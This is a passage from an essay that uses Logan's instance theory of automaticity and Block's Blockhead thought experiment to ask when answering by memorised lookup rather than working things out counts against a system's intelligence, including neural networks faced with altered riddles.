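In 1988, the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed a general account of this change, the instance theory of automaticity. According to *Procedural or declarative deficit in adults with developmental dyslexia?*, the theory is that people start with an algorithm and learn the solutions to particular items as they practice. The skill becomes automatic when retrieving a solution is reliably faster than working it out. This is the reverse of grokking, where memorizing comes first.

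Psychologists can test the theory with an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* describes a test in which people see a letter and write the one two places later in the alphabet, so A + 2 is C. They do 20 pages of these with the same few letters, then two pages with different letters. They should slow down on the new letters if they learned individual answers, but not if practice only made them faster at counting through the alphabet.

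*Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading* reports how children did on a test of this kind. Their times fell quickly at first and then more slowly, closely following a power function, in which the time on the nth repetition is roughly proportional to n^(−c) for some constant c. With new items they slowed almost to their original speed, so most of their gain was tied to particular items.

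We wouldn't say these children became less intelligent as they stopped counting. They had found a quicker way to get answers they could already work out, and they could still count when a new letter came up. Blockhead has no method other than looking answers up.

### If people worked like Block's machine

If Block became convinced that people work like his machine, by searching through stored strings, his view of the machine would depend on what the word "intelligence" refers to. He considers the theory that it refers to whatever kind of information processing people have, much as "water" refers to whatever substance is in lakes and rivers. On this theory, he would have to admit that his machine is intelligent too.

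In a footnote, Block argues for a limit on this. We might discover that Moses was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread tall tales about himself, but we couldn't discover that he was a brick. Similarly, Block thinks a process must meet some minimal description to count as intelligence, and searching through strings doesn't meet it. It seems to follow that if people did nothing but search through strings, they wouldn't be intelligent either, though Block doesn't say so.

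According to the evidence from multiplication and letters, people work like Block's machine only some of the time. If "intelligence" refers to human information processing, whatever that is, then it includes retrieving a memorized answer such as 24. If the word also has a minimal requirement, people can meet it through the other things they do. On either view, a network can't fail to be intelligent merely because it retrieves some of its answers. But the comparison with people doesn't help a network that only retrieves answers, because people also do other things.

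### When lookup counts against intelligence

Lookup counts against a capacity when the task requires working something out and the system can only retrieve stored answers. Suppose a model has stored a famous riddle with its solution. Someone changes a detail so that the solution no longer fits, and the model gives it anyway. If the model fails this way with other riddles too, it has no real capacity to solve them, however many famous ones it gets right. If it can solve the altered versions, retrieving the solution to the original is no more a defect than an adult's remembering that 3 × 8 is 24.

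A right answer to the original riddle is still poor evidence of reasoning, since the model may not have reasoned on that occasion. The same is true of a person who has heard the riddle before.

Retrieval isn't a defect when there is nothing to work out, as in reciting a poem or naming a chief executive. It also isn't a defect when the retrieved item is only a step in a longer process, like the sum of 6 and 9 in column addition. In that case, the system still has to determine when the item is needed and what to do with it.

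Lookup in one part of a system rules out thought in the whole system only if no other part thinks. Finding another mechanism doesn't prove that some other part does. If someone attached a pocket calculator to Blockhead, the system would combine lookup with a general algorithm, and it still wouldn't think.
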